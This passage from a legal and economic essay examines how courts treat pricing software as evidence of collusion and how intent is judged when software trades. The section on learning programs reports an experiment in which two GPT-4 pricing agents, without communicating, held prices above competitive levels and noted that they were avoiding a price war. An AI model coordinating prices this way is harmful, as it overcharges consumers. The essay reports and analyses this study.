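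It is also strange that the courts treated the same software as two different sets of facts. Unless Cendyn supplied the two cities with different versions, Rainmaker either uses one hotel's private data to price another hotel's rooms or it does not. If it does, the Las Vegas guests may have lost because they did not know enough to allege it. If it does not, the Atlantic City hotels will have to go through discovery to prove something the Las Vegas hotels never had to.

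Goerlich and colleagues expected the Atlantic City hotels to ask for Supreme Court review. They point out, as a reason the Court might grant it, that the Justice Department has supported claimants in such cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But the Court usually prefers cases whose facts are fully developed, and it may want to hear from more appeals courts first. Trial judges continue to differ. Holland & Knight (2024), another law firm, saw an emerging consensus that a claim can proceed if competitors knowingly contribute sensitive data that the software uses to set prices for all of them. But in March 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed *Segal v. Amadeus*, another suit over pricing software.

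### Rents: an invitation to share data

RealPage and Yardi sell programs that recommend rents to competing landlords. The lawsuits against RealPage began in late 2022, and most of the private ones ended up before Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Nashville. In December 2023 he refused to dismiss the renters' main claim. He thought the best evidence of an agreement was that each landlord gave RealPage its private data, knowing that RealPage required the same from its competitors and used all of it to recommend rents. In his view, sharing this data would benefit a landlord only if it knew that it was getting the use of its competitors' data in return.

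This is a good argument because it does not depend on prices. Landlords' reactions to their rivals' public prices can explain why rents move together, but not why a landlord would let its rivals benefit from its confidential data. The Third Circuit later made a similar point, and cited antitrust scholars who call the exchange of such information a "super plus factor". A landlord could reply that it had to hand over its data to get good software. That would be more convincing if the software worked nearly as well for a landlord whose competitors did not use it.

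A year later, Judge Robert Lasnik of the Western District of Washington went further in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems, Inc.* (2024), a case about Yardi's RENTmaximizer and ten companies that own or manage flats. According to the renters, Yardi advertised RENTmaximizer as a way to earn more than a competitive market would allow. Landlords who already used it said publicly that they no longer had to offer discounts or worry about being underbid. Lasnik read this as an invitation like the one in *Interstate Circuit*, and found that each new client accepted it by trading its private data for the ability to raise rents safely. He held that the renters had also alleged enough plus factors for the claim to survive even without that reading.

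An obvious weakness of the invitation theory is that almost every seller of business software promises customers higher revenue in its advertisements, whereas the cinema manager's letter told eight named distributors exactly what to do. The theory works only if the landlords understood that the product depended on their rivals' data and on their rivals' following its advice. The renters alleged both. Lasnik listed several findings that could still defeat their claim: that Yardi had advertised the product differently, that the landlords had provided no sensitive private data, or that they had ignored the recommendations often enough to make a common plan unlikely.

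Crenshaw and Lasnik disagreed about which rule to apply. Crenshaw accepted that the renters had plausibly alleged an agreement, but he chose the rule of reason. He pointed out that the renters had not said when each landlord joined, alleged an express agreement, or claimed that the landlords gave up all control of their prices. He also thought economists had not yet studied the practice enough for a court to condemn it outright. Lasnik answered that such gaps in the allegations are reasons to doubt that a conspiracy exists, but have no bearing on whether it is reasonable once a judge assumes it exists. He quoted the Supreme Court's 1940 statement that the machinery used for price-fixing is "immaterial".

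Lasnik's reasoning is hard to fault if the landlords agreed to charge what the program recommended. Crenshaw's caution makes more sense if they agreed only to contribute data, because exchanging information with competitors is not automatically illegal. The judges therefore disagree partly about what the landlords agreed to, which neither could know from a complaint.

Yardi has since asked for summary judgment. According to Multifamily Dive, the company denies using confidential competitor data and bases its defence on its source code. A California state court had already ruled for Yardi on such evidence in *Mach v. Yardi* (2025). *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that the renters replied that Yardi should have to reveal more about how its employees allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents. Their response is sensible because source code cannot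 show what a consultant told a landlord over the phone.

In March 2026 Lasnik dismissed the landlords that lacked a sufficient connection to Washington State for his court to have jurisdiction over them. In mid-October he largely denied Yardi's request and let the renters seek discovery from the remaining landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. The case has gone further than most of its kind, but the October ruling allows more fact-finding before the court settles the arguments and does not find that the renters' evidence is strong enough to win.

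### Settlements and the Justice Department's decree

The RealPage class action ended in settlements, so it will not resolve whether shared pricing software shows an agreement. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported that the court had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October. A judge approving a class settlement must decide that its terms are fair to the people it covers, but does not have to decide who would have won. The amount is substantial, but it does not necessarily mean the renters had a strong claim. They had sued RealPage and about 50 of the country's largest landlords, and a company facing that much litigation has reasons to settle even a weak claim.

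The Justice Department sued RealPage separately in North Carolina in August 2024 and later added several landlords. In November 2025 it proposed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce as a judgment. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and would pay no fine. Its software could no longer use competitors' private data when calculating a rent. The software could still be trained on such data if they were at least twelve months old, but not to estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to accept a monitor and change features that limited price cuts or brought competing landlords' prices into line. A judge can enter such a decree only after a public comment period and a finding that it is in the public interest, and the Department was receiving comments in January 2026. The landlords have been settling one by one. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches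 DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reported the latest settlement, by a Dallas property manager, in July 2026.

The terms of the RealPage decree help clarify what "pooling" might mean, though the decree is not evidence that RealPage broke the law. A program can feed a rival's current prices into today's recommendation. It can also use old data from many landlords to learn, for example, how demand falls in winter. The Justice Department evidently considered the first use much more dangerous. The hotel guests' complaints and the two appeals court rulings do not clearly distinguish the two uses, and an expert who examines Rainmaker may find that it does only one of them.

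Public authorities have brought several other cases. A Tennessee federal judge ruled in July 2026 that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for residents whom the class settlements already cover (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In Oregon, a judge refused to dismiss the state's suit against RealPage (Nguyen, 2026, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*, a press release from the state's lawyers). The judge in the District of Columbia's own case has cancelled the 29 March 2027 date for its jury trial (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). As of December 2026, no jury has decided whether landlords who shared one of these programs had an agreement.

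### California's AB 325 and other new laws

Some legislatures have changed the rules by statute. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. A complaint is now sufficient if the facts it alleges make an agreement plausible. The claimant need not allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

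Under California's new rule, a claimant must still make the agreement plausible, so a complaint that says only that rivals bought the same program and that prices rose could still fail. In *Duffy* the Western District of Washington was already applying much the same standard under federal law, because the Ninth Circuit does not require claimants to rule out independent conduct in a complaint. The new rule matters most in California's own courts, and where judges would otherwise demand at the start of a case what the law requires only later. It does not change the burden of proof at trial or the stricter test that antitrust claimants face at summary judgment. Its effect on Cartwright Act claims in federal court is doubtful, since the Supreme Court held in *Berk v. Choy* that the federal rules determine what a complaint there must contain.

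The bill's other provisions may prove more important. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data, public or private, to recommend or influence a price. Using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy remains unlawful. It is now also unlawful to use or distribute one while coercing another person to adopt its recommended price, and a claimant who proves this does not have to show that competitors agreed with each other. A vendor that scored its clients on how rarely they overrode the software might face a claim under that provision, although a score is some way short of coercion.

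Several cities have passed rent laws under which claimants don't have to prove an agreement. Morgan Lewis' *algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) lists an ordinance in Hoboken, New Jersey, that prohibits landlords from using any software to recommend rents, and one in Seattle with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. Renters have already sued under the Seattle ordinance in federal court there. Under a law like Hoboken's, a claimant has to show that the landlord used the software, which is much easier than proving what the landlord intended.

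Courts may strike down some of these laws. New York also banned building owners from using such software to set rents, and RealPage argued that the ban restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. In autumn 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked the law, finding the company "marginally" likely to succeed, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Even if RealPage's argument holds, it would not help companies that agree on prices, because the law has never protected price-fixing just because the conspirators communicated in words.

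### Facts that would settle the question at trial

A jury in Atlantic City or Seattle would first need to know what data went into each recommendation. An expert can test this by keeping one hotel's inputs the same, changing a rival's private prices or occupancy, and seeing whether the recommended rate moves, then repeating the test with only public prices changed. If rivals' private data make no difference, and the vendor did not use them in training, the inference that persuaded the Third Circuit loses most of its support. The claimants could still win with direct proof that the hotels or landlords agreed, but the software would then be little more than a means of carrying out the agreement.

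If the data do make a difference, it then matters whether the customers knew. Contracts, sales presentations, training materials and e-mails would be the natural places to look. For a company that joined late, the date it learned about the others also matters.

Each defendant's own records would have to replace the 90 percent figure. They should show how often the defendant changed a recommended price, in which direction, and what happened afterwards. A manager who accepts nine recommendations out of ten may agree with them or may be too busy to check. Overrides that lowered the price to win customers from a rival would be good evidence of independence. Records showing that managers asked for such reductions and the vendor talked them out of it would be much worse for the defendants.

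Economists would also have to estimate what prices would have been without the shared data. They could compare prices at companies that used the program with prices at similar companies that did not, and check whether prices changed when a new competitor's data entered the system. Higher prices would not prove an agreement, since better forecasts can also raise prices. But a rise that appeared only where several close competitors used the program would be harder to explain by better forecasts.

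The most useful evidence would show whether each company's cooperation depended on the others'. A landlord who independently decides that the software gives good advice should be willing to keep following it after his competitors cancel their subscriptions, and may even prefer to be its only local user, while one who is part of an agreement has reason to worry about whether the others are complying. If a landlord e-mailed the vendor to ask whether the building across the street was following its recommendations, and the vendor said it was, the exchange would come close to the assurances that judges look for in ordinary price-fixing cases. Without such an exchange, jurors would have to decide whether a company that knowingly gave the system its private data, benefited from its competitors' data, and usually charged the recommended price was relying on those competitors to do the same.

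## Platforms and self-learning software as evidence of price collusion

The hotel guests and renters had no record of competitors promising each other anything, so they had to rely largely on what the software did. Investigators had much better evidence in two cases about posters sold on Amazon, where people agreed on prices and then used software to carry out the agreement. A platform that applies one price rule to many sellers leaves less evidence of an agreement, and programs that learn on their own to keep prices high may leave none.

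### Agreements that people turned into code

David Topkins, a director at a Californian company, wrote code to carry out a price agreement with rival poster sellers. The company and its rivals used commercial software that collected competitors' prices on Amazon Marketplace and applied the seller's pricing rules. According to the charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), he and his rivals agreed to adopt specific algorithms so that their prices would change together. They also exchanged information on prices and sales to check that everyone complied.

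In a criminal case the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a far stricter standard than in civil cases. At trial, prosecutors would have had to prove that the conspiracy existed, that Topkins knowingly joined it, and that it affected trade between states. He pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice agreed to recommend a fine of $20,000, the bottom of the range for a scheme that affected $575,000 of sales. Topkins promised to help with the wider investigation.

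Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dealt with a similar scheme in *Case 50223* (2016), using e-mails and interviews to trace how two poster sellers quarrelled, reached an agreement and then turned to software. GB eye supplied posters to Trod, a retailer, but also sold them on Amazon's British site, often for less than Trod charged. Trod complained, and in March 2011 a GB eye employee stopped cutting some prices to calm things down. GB eye's Monday orders fell from 416 to 231 in a week. He then agreed with a senior Trod employee that neither company would undercut the other unless another seller was cheaper.

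GB eye and Trod did not trust each other at first. The GB eye employee lowered about five prices to Trod's level to see whether Trod's program would still undercut them. It did, and he asked Trod to "switch off the re-pricing against our products". Changing thousands of prices by hand was soon too much work, so in April GB eye bought its own program. The employee set it to undercut other sellers by 25p but only match Trod, and told colleagues that the two companies now had the same price on 99 percent of listings. Trod put GB eye on its own program's "ignore list", and during a later argument threatened to remove it.

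The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015. GB eye reported it and received immunity, while Trod admitted the infringement and was fined £163,371, according to a CMA press release. This was a finding of fact, although neither company contested the main evidence.

Even without the e-mails, the settings would have been useful evidence. A rule that undercuts everyone except one named rival needs an explanation. GB eye had one, since Trod was an important wholesale customer that it did not want to lose, and a supplier may decide on its own not to undercut a customer. But that would not explain why Trod's program also avoided undercutting GB eye. Two such rules, written by people at competing companies and starting within weeks of each other, would be a good plus factor.

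### A discount cap announced by message

The Lithuanian travel agencies in *Eturas* could coordinate discounts without contacting each other. They sold package holidays through E-TURAS, an online booking system with an internal mailbox, run by the company Eturas. On 25 August 2009, the company's director e-mailed at least one agency, asking it to vote on lowering online discounts. Two days later, the system's administrator used the internal mailbox to tell at least two agencies that the system would cap discounts at 3 percent, starting that afternoon. Agencies had to take extra technical steps to offer larger discounts.

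Lithuania's Competition Council held Eturas and 30 agencies responsible, reasoning that any agency that stayed silent could expect the others to keep to the cap. Some agencies said they had never read the message, and some had sold nothing through the system in that period. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could presume that the agencies had known about the message.

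EU law forbids agreements that restrict competition and also "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. The competition authority must prove that the companies coordinated, that they then acted on the market, and that the coordination influenced what they did. The January 2016 judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces in full, treats what a travel agency knew and whether it took part as separate questions.

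The Court held that the presumption of innocence prevents a judge from concluding, just because the administrator sent the message, that an agency ought to have known about it. But if other "objective and consistent" evidence supports that conclusion, the judge may presume that the agency knew from the day of the message. The Court gave no examples of such evidence, but one might be that an agency began advertising a 3 percent discount soon after the message, as eight did. The agency can rebut the presumption by proving that it did not receive the message, did not look at that section of the system, or looked only later. Judges may not require it to take unrealistic steps to do so.

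If an agency knew of the message, a court may presume that it took part, because it tacitly accepted the plan. The agency can rebut this presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the cap or reported it to the authorities. Since an agency could not know who else had received the message, a clear objection to the administrator may be enough. The agency can also show that it consistently gave discounts above 3 percent, which would break the link between the message and its conduct.

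If an authority cannot show that an agency knew of the message, it cannot infer participation merely from the fact that the agency's bookings ran through a capped system, and needs other evidence that the agency accepted the cap. This is close to the tool view of software, but once knowledge is established, the Court infers agreement much more readily than that view would allow. A drawback is that an agency that neglects its mailbox is better off than one that reads its messages and does nothing, although a judge can disbelieve an agency that denies seeing the message if its prices changed around the time it was sent.

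An American jury could draw similar inferences from these facts under *Interstate Circuit*, where the film distributors knew of a joint plan and went along with it. The main difference is that under *Eturas* a company that knew and stayed silent has to produce evidence to clear itself, while an American claimant bears the burden of persuading the jury throughout.

### Three rulings on taxi fares

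Ride-hailing apps also set one pricing rule for many sellers. If the drivers are independent businesses, they compete with each other but all charge fares set by one algorithm. If they are employees, a single company is setting its own prices, so there is no agreement among competitors. Uber denies that it employs its drivers, and that position exposed it to a price-fixing claim.

Spencer Meyer, a passenger, sued Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive and an occasional Uber driver, alleging that he had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among the drivers. In *Meyer v. Kalanick*, Judge Rakoff (2016) refused to dismiss the case. He found it plausible that drivers signed up on the understanding that all the others were accepting the same pricing algorithm, which protected each of them from being undercut. Kalanick's lawyers replied that each driver had a good independent reason to join,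 because the app finds passengers and handles payment. Rakoff thought a driver could want both those services and the protection. The lawyers also argued that a conspiracy of hundreds of thousands of drivers was physically impossible, but Rakoff answered that smartphones had made it possible to organise one.

Meyer also alleged that Uber held social events for drivers, including a picnic for more than 150 in Oregon, and that New York drivers had jointly negotiated higher fares in 2014. These allegations supported his claim, but the court relied mainly on the shared terms. The weakest part of its reasoning is the assumption that accepting the fares would be against a driver's interest unless other drivers accepted them too. Uber offered no other terms, and a driver who needed passengers might have accepted the fares regardless of what other drivers charged.

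No court decided whether Meyer was right. In 2017 Rakoff sent the dispute to private arbitration, and in February 2020 the arbitrator ruled for Uber. Meyer asked the court to set the award aside, partly because the arbitrator had remarked that he would need security if he ruled Uber illegal. Rakoff (2020) refused in *Meyer v. Kalanick*, finding that the remark was a joke. The order does not give the arbitrator's reasons, so the result is of little help to later courts.

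In India a lawyer, Samir Agrawal, made much the same allegation against Uber and its local rival Ola in 2018. The Competition Commission of India closed the matter within three months without ordering an investigation. According to Justice Nariman (2020) in *Samir Agrawal v. Competition Commission of India*, the commission saw no agreement among drivers to let the platform set their prices, and held that there must be a "meeting of minds". It thought a hub-and-spoke cartel generally requires competitors to pass sensitive information through the hub, but these drivers did not know each other and had no opportunity to coordinate. An appeal tribunal agreed and dismissed *Meyer* as foreign law with no application in India. The Supreme Court disagreed with the tribunal about Agrawal's right to bring the case, but let stand the findings that the drivers acted independently.

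Webtaxi ran a booking service for several competing taxi companies in Luxembourg. Its algorithm calculated each fare from factors such as distance and traffic, and neither the passenger nor the driver could negotiate it. According to the law firm Arendt & Medernach (2018), Luxembourg's Competition Council first established that this was a price-fixing agreement between competitors, which Luxembourg law normally presumes to be harmful, and then asked whether it qualified for an exemption. The law firm CMS's *Competition law and algorithms* reports that the Council granted one on 7 June 2018, taking account of economic and environmental benefits.

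| | *Meyer* | *Samir Agrawal* | *Webtaxi* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage** | Motion to dismiss | Closed without an investigation | Decision after an investigation |
| **Could a driver charge less?** | The judge assumed not | The appeal tribunal accepted that Uber drivers could | No |
| **Agreement between competitors** | Plausibly alleged | None | Found |
| **Outcome** | Uber won in arbitration | Closure upheld | Exempted |

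Much of the difference comes from the stage at which each body stopped. Uber's American contract also gave drivers the right to charge less than the algorithm's fare, but Meyer alleged that the app gave them no way to do so, and Rakoff had to accept that allegation for the time being. The Indian tribunal accepted that Uber drivers were free to negotiate a lower fare, although Agrawal had alleged the opposite. Trip records would have shown whether any driver had ever charged less, but the commission never collected them.

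The decisions also differ over what counts as an agreement. Rakoff thought it could be enough that each driver knew the others were accepting the same terms. The Indian commission required some understanding between the drivers themselves. In Luxembourg, competing companies had let one binding system set their fares, and the Council treated that as an agreement.

Each body considered the benefits of the system at a different point. The Indian commission found no cartel partly because app fares were often much lower than independent drivers would have charged. The Luxembourg Council considered benefits only after it had found an agreement. Under the equivalent EU exemption, a company that claims the exemption must prove that it meets the conditions. In New York, benefits would not have justified an agreement among the drivers, because it would have been illegal per se. They would have counted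 against Meyer's alternative claim, which concerned Uber's separate contracts with each driver and fell under the rule of reason.

Luxembourg's approach seems the clearest of the three. It lets an authority acknowledge that a fare is common and requires a company that wants to keep the system to show why passengers are better off.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In all these cases a person wrote the pricing rule or ran the platform. Economists have also studied programs that learn to charge high prices without such a rule or platform. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices, recorded how profitable each was given recent prices, and gradually settled on the most profitable. The programs could not communicate and were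 not told to cooperate, but they consistently came to charge more than competing sellers would.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, so the first gained little, and both gradually returned to the high price. Economists expect a cartel to hold together in this way, with each member keeping its price high because a cut would bring retaliation. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made it doubtful that the same would happen in a real market.

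Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for evidence of collusion at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there must report their price changes, so the economists had detailed price data, but they did not know which stations had bought the software. They inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change prices more often and in smaller steps, and to respond faster to its rivals. Stations might also have adopted software because their local market was changing, which would distort a simple comparison. The economists therefore used adoption across each station's brand, reasoning that head office makes that decision without regard to any one local market.

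Margins rose by about 9 percent on average at stations that adopted the software and had competitors nearby. There was no such increase at stations without local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent when both did. The increase started only about a year after both had switched, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn.

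The result for stations without competitors is the most informative, because software that simply forecast demand better should have helped them too. The study still cannot show what any program was doing, since the economists inferred adoption and had no access to the code. They also could not tell whether two neighbouring stations used the same vendor, in which case the explanation might be shared data, as in the hotel and rent cases.

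Language models seem to need much less time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent received past prices and its own results, and wrote notes for later rounds. In the basic version of the simulated market, where a unit cost 1 to supply, two competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92.

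The experiment tested two sets of instructions, both of which asked the agent for the highest long-run profit. The first also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability, and the second reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, and clearly higher with the first. Neither text would alarm a company's lawyer. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be with current models.

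The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. A claimant who obtained such notes in discovery would have a readable account of why the price stayed up, which a table of learned numbers cannot provide. But aiming to avoid a price war is not an agreement with the other seller, and Ohlhausen's gas station owners had the same aim without breaking the law.

### The proof a court would need

As of December 2026, no court or competition authority appears to have ruled against companies solely because their separate programs learned to keep prices high. Such a case would be very hard to win under current legal tests.

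If two petrol stations buy different pricing programs without any contact and their margins rise a year later, a claimant in the United States could show parallel conduct and perhaps some plus factors, but would have no reason to think that the owners had reached an understanding. Her case would be weaker than that of the Atlantic City guests, who could at least allege that every hotel knew the system used the others' private data. California's new law would probably not help her, because its definition covers an algorithm that two or more people use, and the stations use different ones. In the EU, she would have to show some direct or indirect contact between the owners. She could argue that the programs communicate through their prices, but a posted price is also an offer to customers.

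An expert could repeat the researchers' test on the real programs by feeding each one a false price cut by its rival and recording the response. A program that retaliates by cutting its own price and then raises it again has learned a strategy that economists would call collusive. This would be strong evidence of why prices are high, but it would not show that the owners agreed to anything. An owner who discovers what his program does and leaves it running is still acting alone.

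Economic studies showing that pricing programs can learn to avoid undercutting each other can help defendants. The *Eturas* judgment allows a court to infer coordination from coincidences only "in the absence of another plausible explanation". Companies accused of a secret cartel can now argue that their programs learned this behavior and that nobody planned it. To rebut this, a claimant would need the programs' training records and settings to show either that the high prices began before the software could have learned them or that they depended on a rule someone wrote.

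The claimant's case would be stronger if a person had communicated with both stations. For example, one vendor might have supplied the program to both and e-mailed its clients that margins recover faster when nobody overrides it to cut prices. Under *Eturas*, an owner who knew of that message and did not object might have to prove that he had regularly cut his prices anyway.

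## Whose state of mind counts when software acts

A petrol station owner who learns that his pricing program punishes rivals' price cuts, and leaves it running, has not agreed to anything with those rivals, but he knows what the program is doing. In other areas of law, a person's state of mind can decide a case. A contract may not bind a buyer if the seller knew the buyer was making a mistake. A trader commits a crime if he places certain orders intending to withdraw them, and a fraud victim must show that the lie influenced him. When software makes the trade or approves the payment, often nobody knows about it until later, so courts have had to decide whose mind to examine and at what time.

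### Trades at 250 times the market price

In 2017 a company called Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the offers on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to this program, which lost its price data and stopped placing orders. The exchange ran short of offers over the next six days.

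Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining offers that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The best offers soon came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program based its prices on other offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the program, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few offers to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades.

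Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably. B2C2 won at trial, and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld that result on the contract claim by four judges to one in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

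The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because the programs on both sides were deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Such a program does only what its programmer told it to do, so the judges traced the trade back to Boonen. The trial judge had used the example of a kitchen blender, where the purpose that matters is that of the person who fills it and switches it on. Someone who switches on trading software, however, contributes very little to what it does.

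B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of the contract should count. Two academics pointed out that, under this rule, nobody who trades by algorithm would ever be found to know about the other side's mistake, however obvious. The majority therefore looked at the whole period from the writing of the program to the contract. The later part of that period matters because somebody may discover a mistake while the program is running and leave the program on to profit from it.

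The majority asked whether Boonen knew, when he wrote the program, that its offer would "only ever" attract someone who was making a mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He did not have to foresee the particular mistake. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not thought about customers who trade with borrowed money, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the appeal judges saw no reason to disagree. They also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

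The words "only ever" make the test very hard to meet. A programmer who expected nearly all such trades to be mistakes could still fall outside it, because a few might be genuine. In the next paragraph the majority state the test more loosely: it is enough that the programmer contemplated that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. The difference did not matter for Boonen, but it could matter a great deal for someone who sets absurd prices in the hope of catching errors.

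Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the majority should have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he would have let Quoine undo the trades. On the morning after the trades, Boonen had e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave this e-mail little weight because it came after the contracts. Mance considered it the best evidence in the case because he thought it showed that any trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

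The majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms, and that it would be artificial to imagine a meeting that never happened. Mance's result still seems fairer, at least where no third party has lost out and a court can return what each side paid. His test is less suitable for accusations of fraud or other wrongdoing, because it would treat the defendant as having known something he learned only afterwards.

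### A decoy written into the code

The design of B2C2's software helped clear its programmer, but in a US case the design of two programs helped convict Michael Coscia, the futures trader who had ordered them. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 2011 a designer, Jeremiah Park, built the programs for Coscia, who made $1.4 million from them in about ten weeks.

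When Coscia wanted to sell, the software placed a small sell order slightly above the market price, then several large buy orders at rising prices. Other traders reacted to the apparent demand, the price rose, and someone filled the small order. The software then cancelled the large orders and reversed the process to buy back at a lower price. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second.

This is spoofing, which Congress made a crime in 2010 and defined as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Coscia had this intent when he placed the orders, although the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and he cannot have thought about each one. A jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals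 court in Chicago, upheld the verdict. At that stage judges ask only whether a rational jury could have reached it.

Coscia's programs cancelled most of their orders, but that proved little by itself. His lawyers noted that high-frequency traders, who use software to trade within fractions of a second, cancel 98 percent of their orders. The difference between his small and large orders stood out. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 percent of his small orders and only 0.08 percent of his large ones. An official from another exchange testified that traders normally use one order size, with one cancellation rate.

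This gap resulted from the programs' rules, which cancelled a large order after a short time, usually milliseconds, or once somebody had accepted part of it, or once the small order had gone through. The judges contrasted this with a "fill-or-kill" order, which a trader cancels unless somebody accepts all of it immediately. That trader wants the deal, whereas Coscia's rules cancelled his large orders just when he was about to get a deal. Before the trial, a regulator asked him why only the large orders worked this way, and he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

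Park, who designed the program, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Without that testimony, Coscia could have suggested that the cancellation rules were Park's idea. Such testimony matters whenever one person writes a program and another uses it, which was not an issue in *Quoine* because Boonen did both. The Seventh Circuit relied on the rules, the trading record and the testimony together, and did not say that the code alone would have been enough.

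The same court has since confirmed that spoofing is a kind of fraud. In *United States v. Smith* (2025), it rejected three former JPMorgan traders' argument that their orders had not misrepresented any essential element of the bargain, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's note *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

### Whether an automated system can be deceived

Coscia's large orders worked mainly because other firms' algorithms responded to them. A firm that sues for deceit in England must normally show that it relied on a false statement, which is difficult if only a computer processed the statement. Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, had a similar problem in one of the largest fraud claims to reach an English court.

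Danish companies withhold tax from dividends, and some foreign shareholders can claim it back. Between 2012 and 2015 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid about 12.1 billion kroner (£1.4 billion) on 4,170 invalid refund claims that arose from elaborate share trades around dividend dates. SKAT sued the people behind the trades, alleging that the refund documents falsely stated, among other things, that the claimants had owned shares and received dividends after tax. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Andrew Baker dismissed all of SKAT's disputed claims in the Commercial Court after a year-long trial.

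Baker accepted that a person can deceive an automated system. Suppose an online form has a box that applicants tick to state a fact, and the software rejects any form without the tick. If the designers required the tick because they wanted that statement, a false one induces the approval even though nobody reads it. Baker reasoned that the designers rely on the statement in advance, and that each approval completes their reliance. He called this "systemic reliance" and saw no reason to limit it to computers, since a clerk who only checks that the right boxes are ticked is in the same position.

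Sven Nielsen, a clerk at SKAT, processed up to 80 claims a day, checking that the documents were there and that the figures agreed. His job did not require him to think about what the documents meant, so his beliefs had no effect on whether SKAT paid. SKAT therefore had to show that whoever designed the process thought the documents would contain the statements it was suing over.

SKAT called no witness who could say that the false statements had persuaded it, so it relied on a presumption. If someone makes a false statement that is likely to persuade, an English court will presume that it did, and the presumption is especially strong in cases of fraud. But the presumption does not reverse the burden of proof, and the other evidence suggested that SKAT had not been persuaded. In 2006 a single claimant had asked for more than half of all the tax due on one company's dividend. Senior officials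 then discussed how the usual documents did not show whether a claimant was entitled to anything. SKAT later simplified the form and stopped requiring the company to certify that it had deducted tax. Baker concluded that SKAT knew it was probably paying invalid claims. He also found that most of the alleged statements were not in the documents.

*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, treats the ruling as a warning to companies that use AI, but it goes too far in saying that an automated system's inadequacy "will be fatal" to a claim of this kind. The Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025) states that a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the victim should have spotted the fraud. A poorly protected system can still be deceived if its designers built it around a fact that the fraudster misstated. The commentary is more convincing when it says that a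 company will need to explain how its system works and why. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

A ruling by the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries and British territories, may help companies with automated systems. According to Hausfeld's *Commercial Disputes Year in Review 2025*, the court confirmed in *Credit Suisse Life v Ivanishvili* that a victim of deceit need not have been consciously aware of the false statement at the time. The victim must still show that the statement made a difference, which SKAT failed to do.

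### A letter without a decision

Australian judges have been less willing to accept a system's design as a substitute for a human state of mind. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer with a large debt had asked the tax office to cancel the interest on it. An official entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter saying that he could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that it had not cancelled the rest of the interest.

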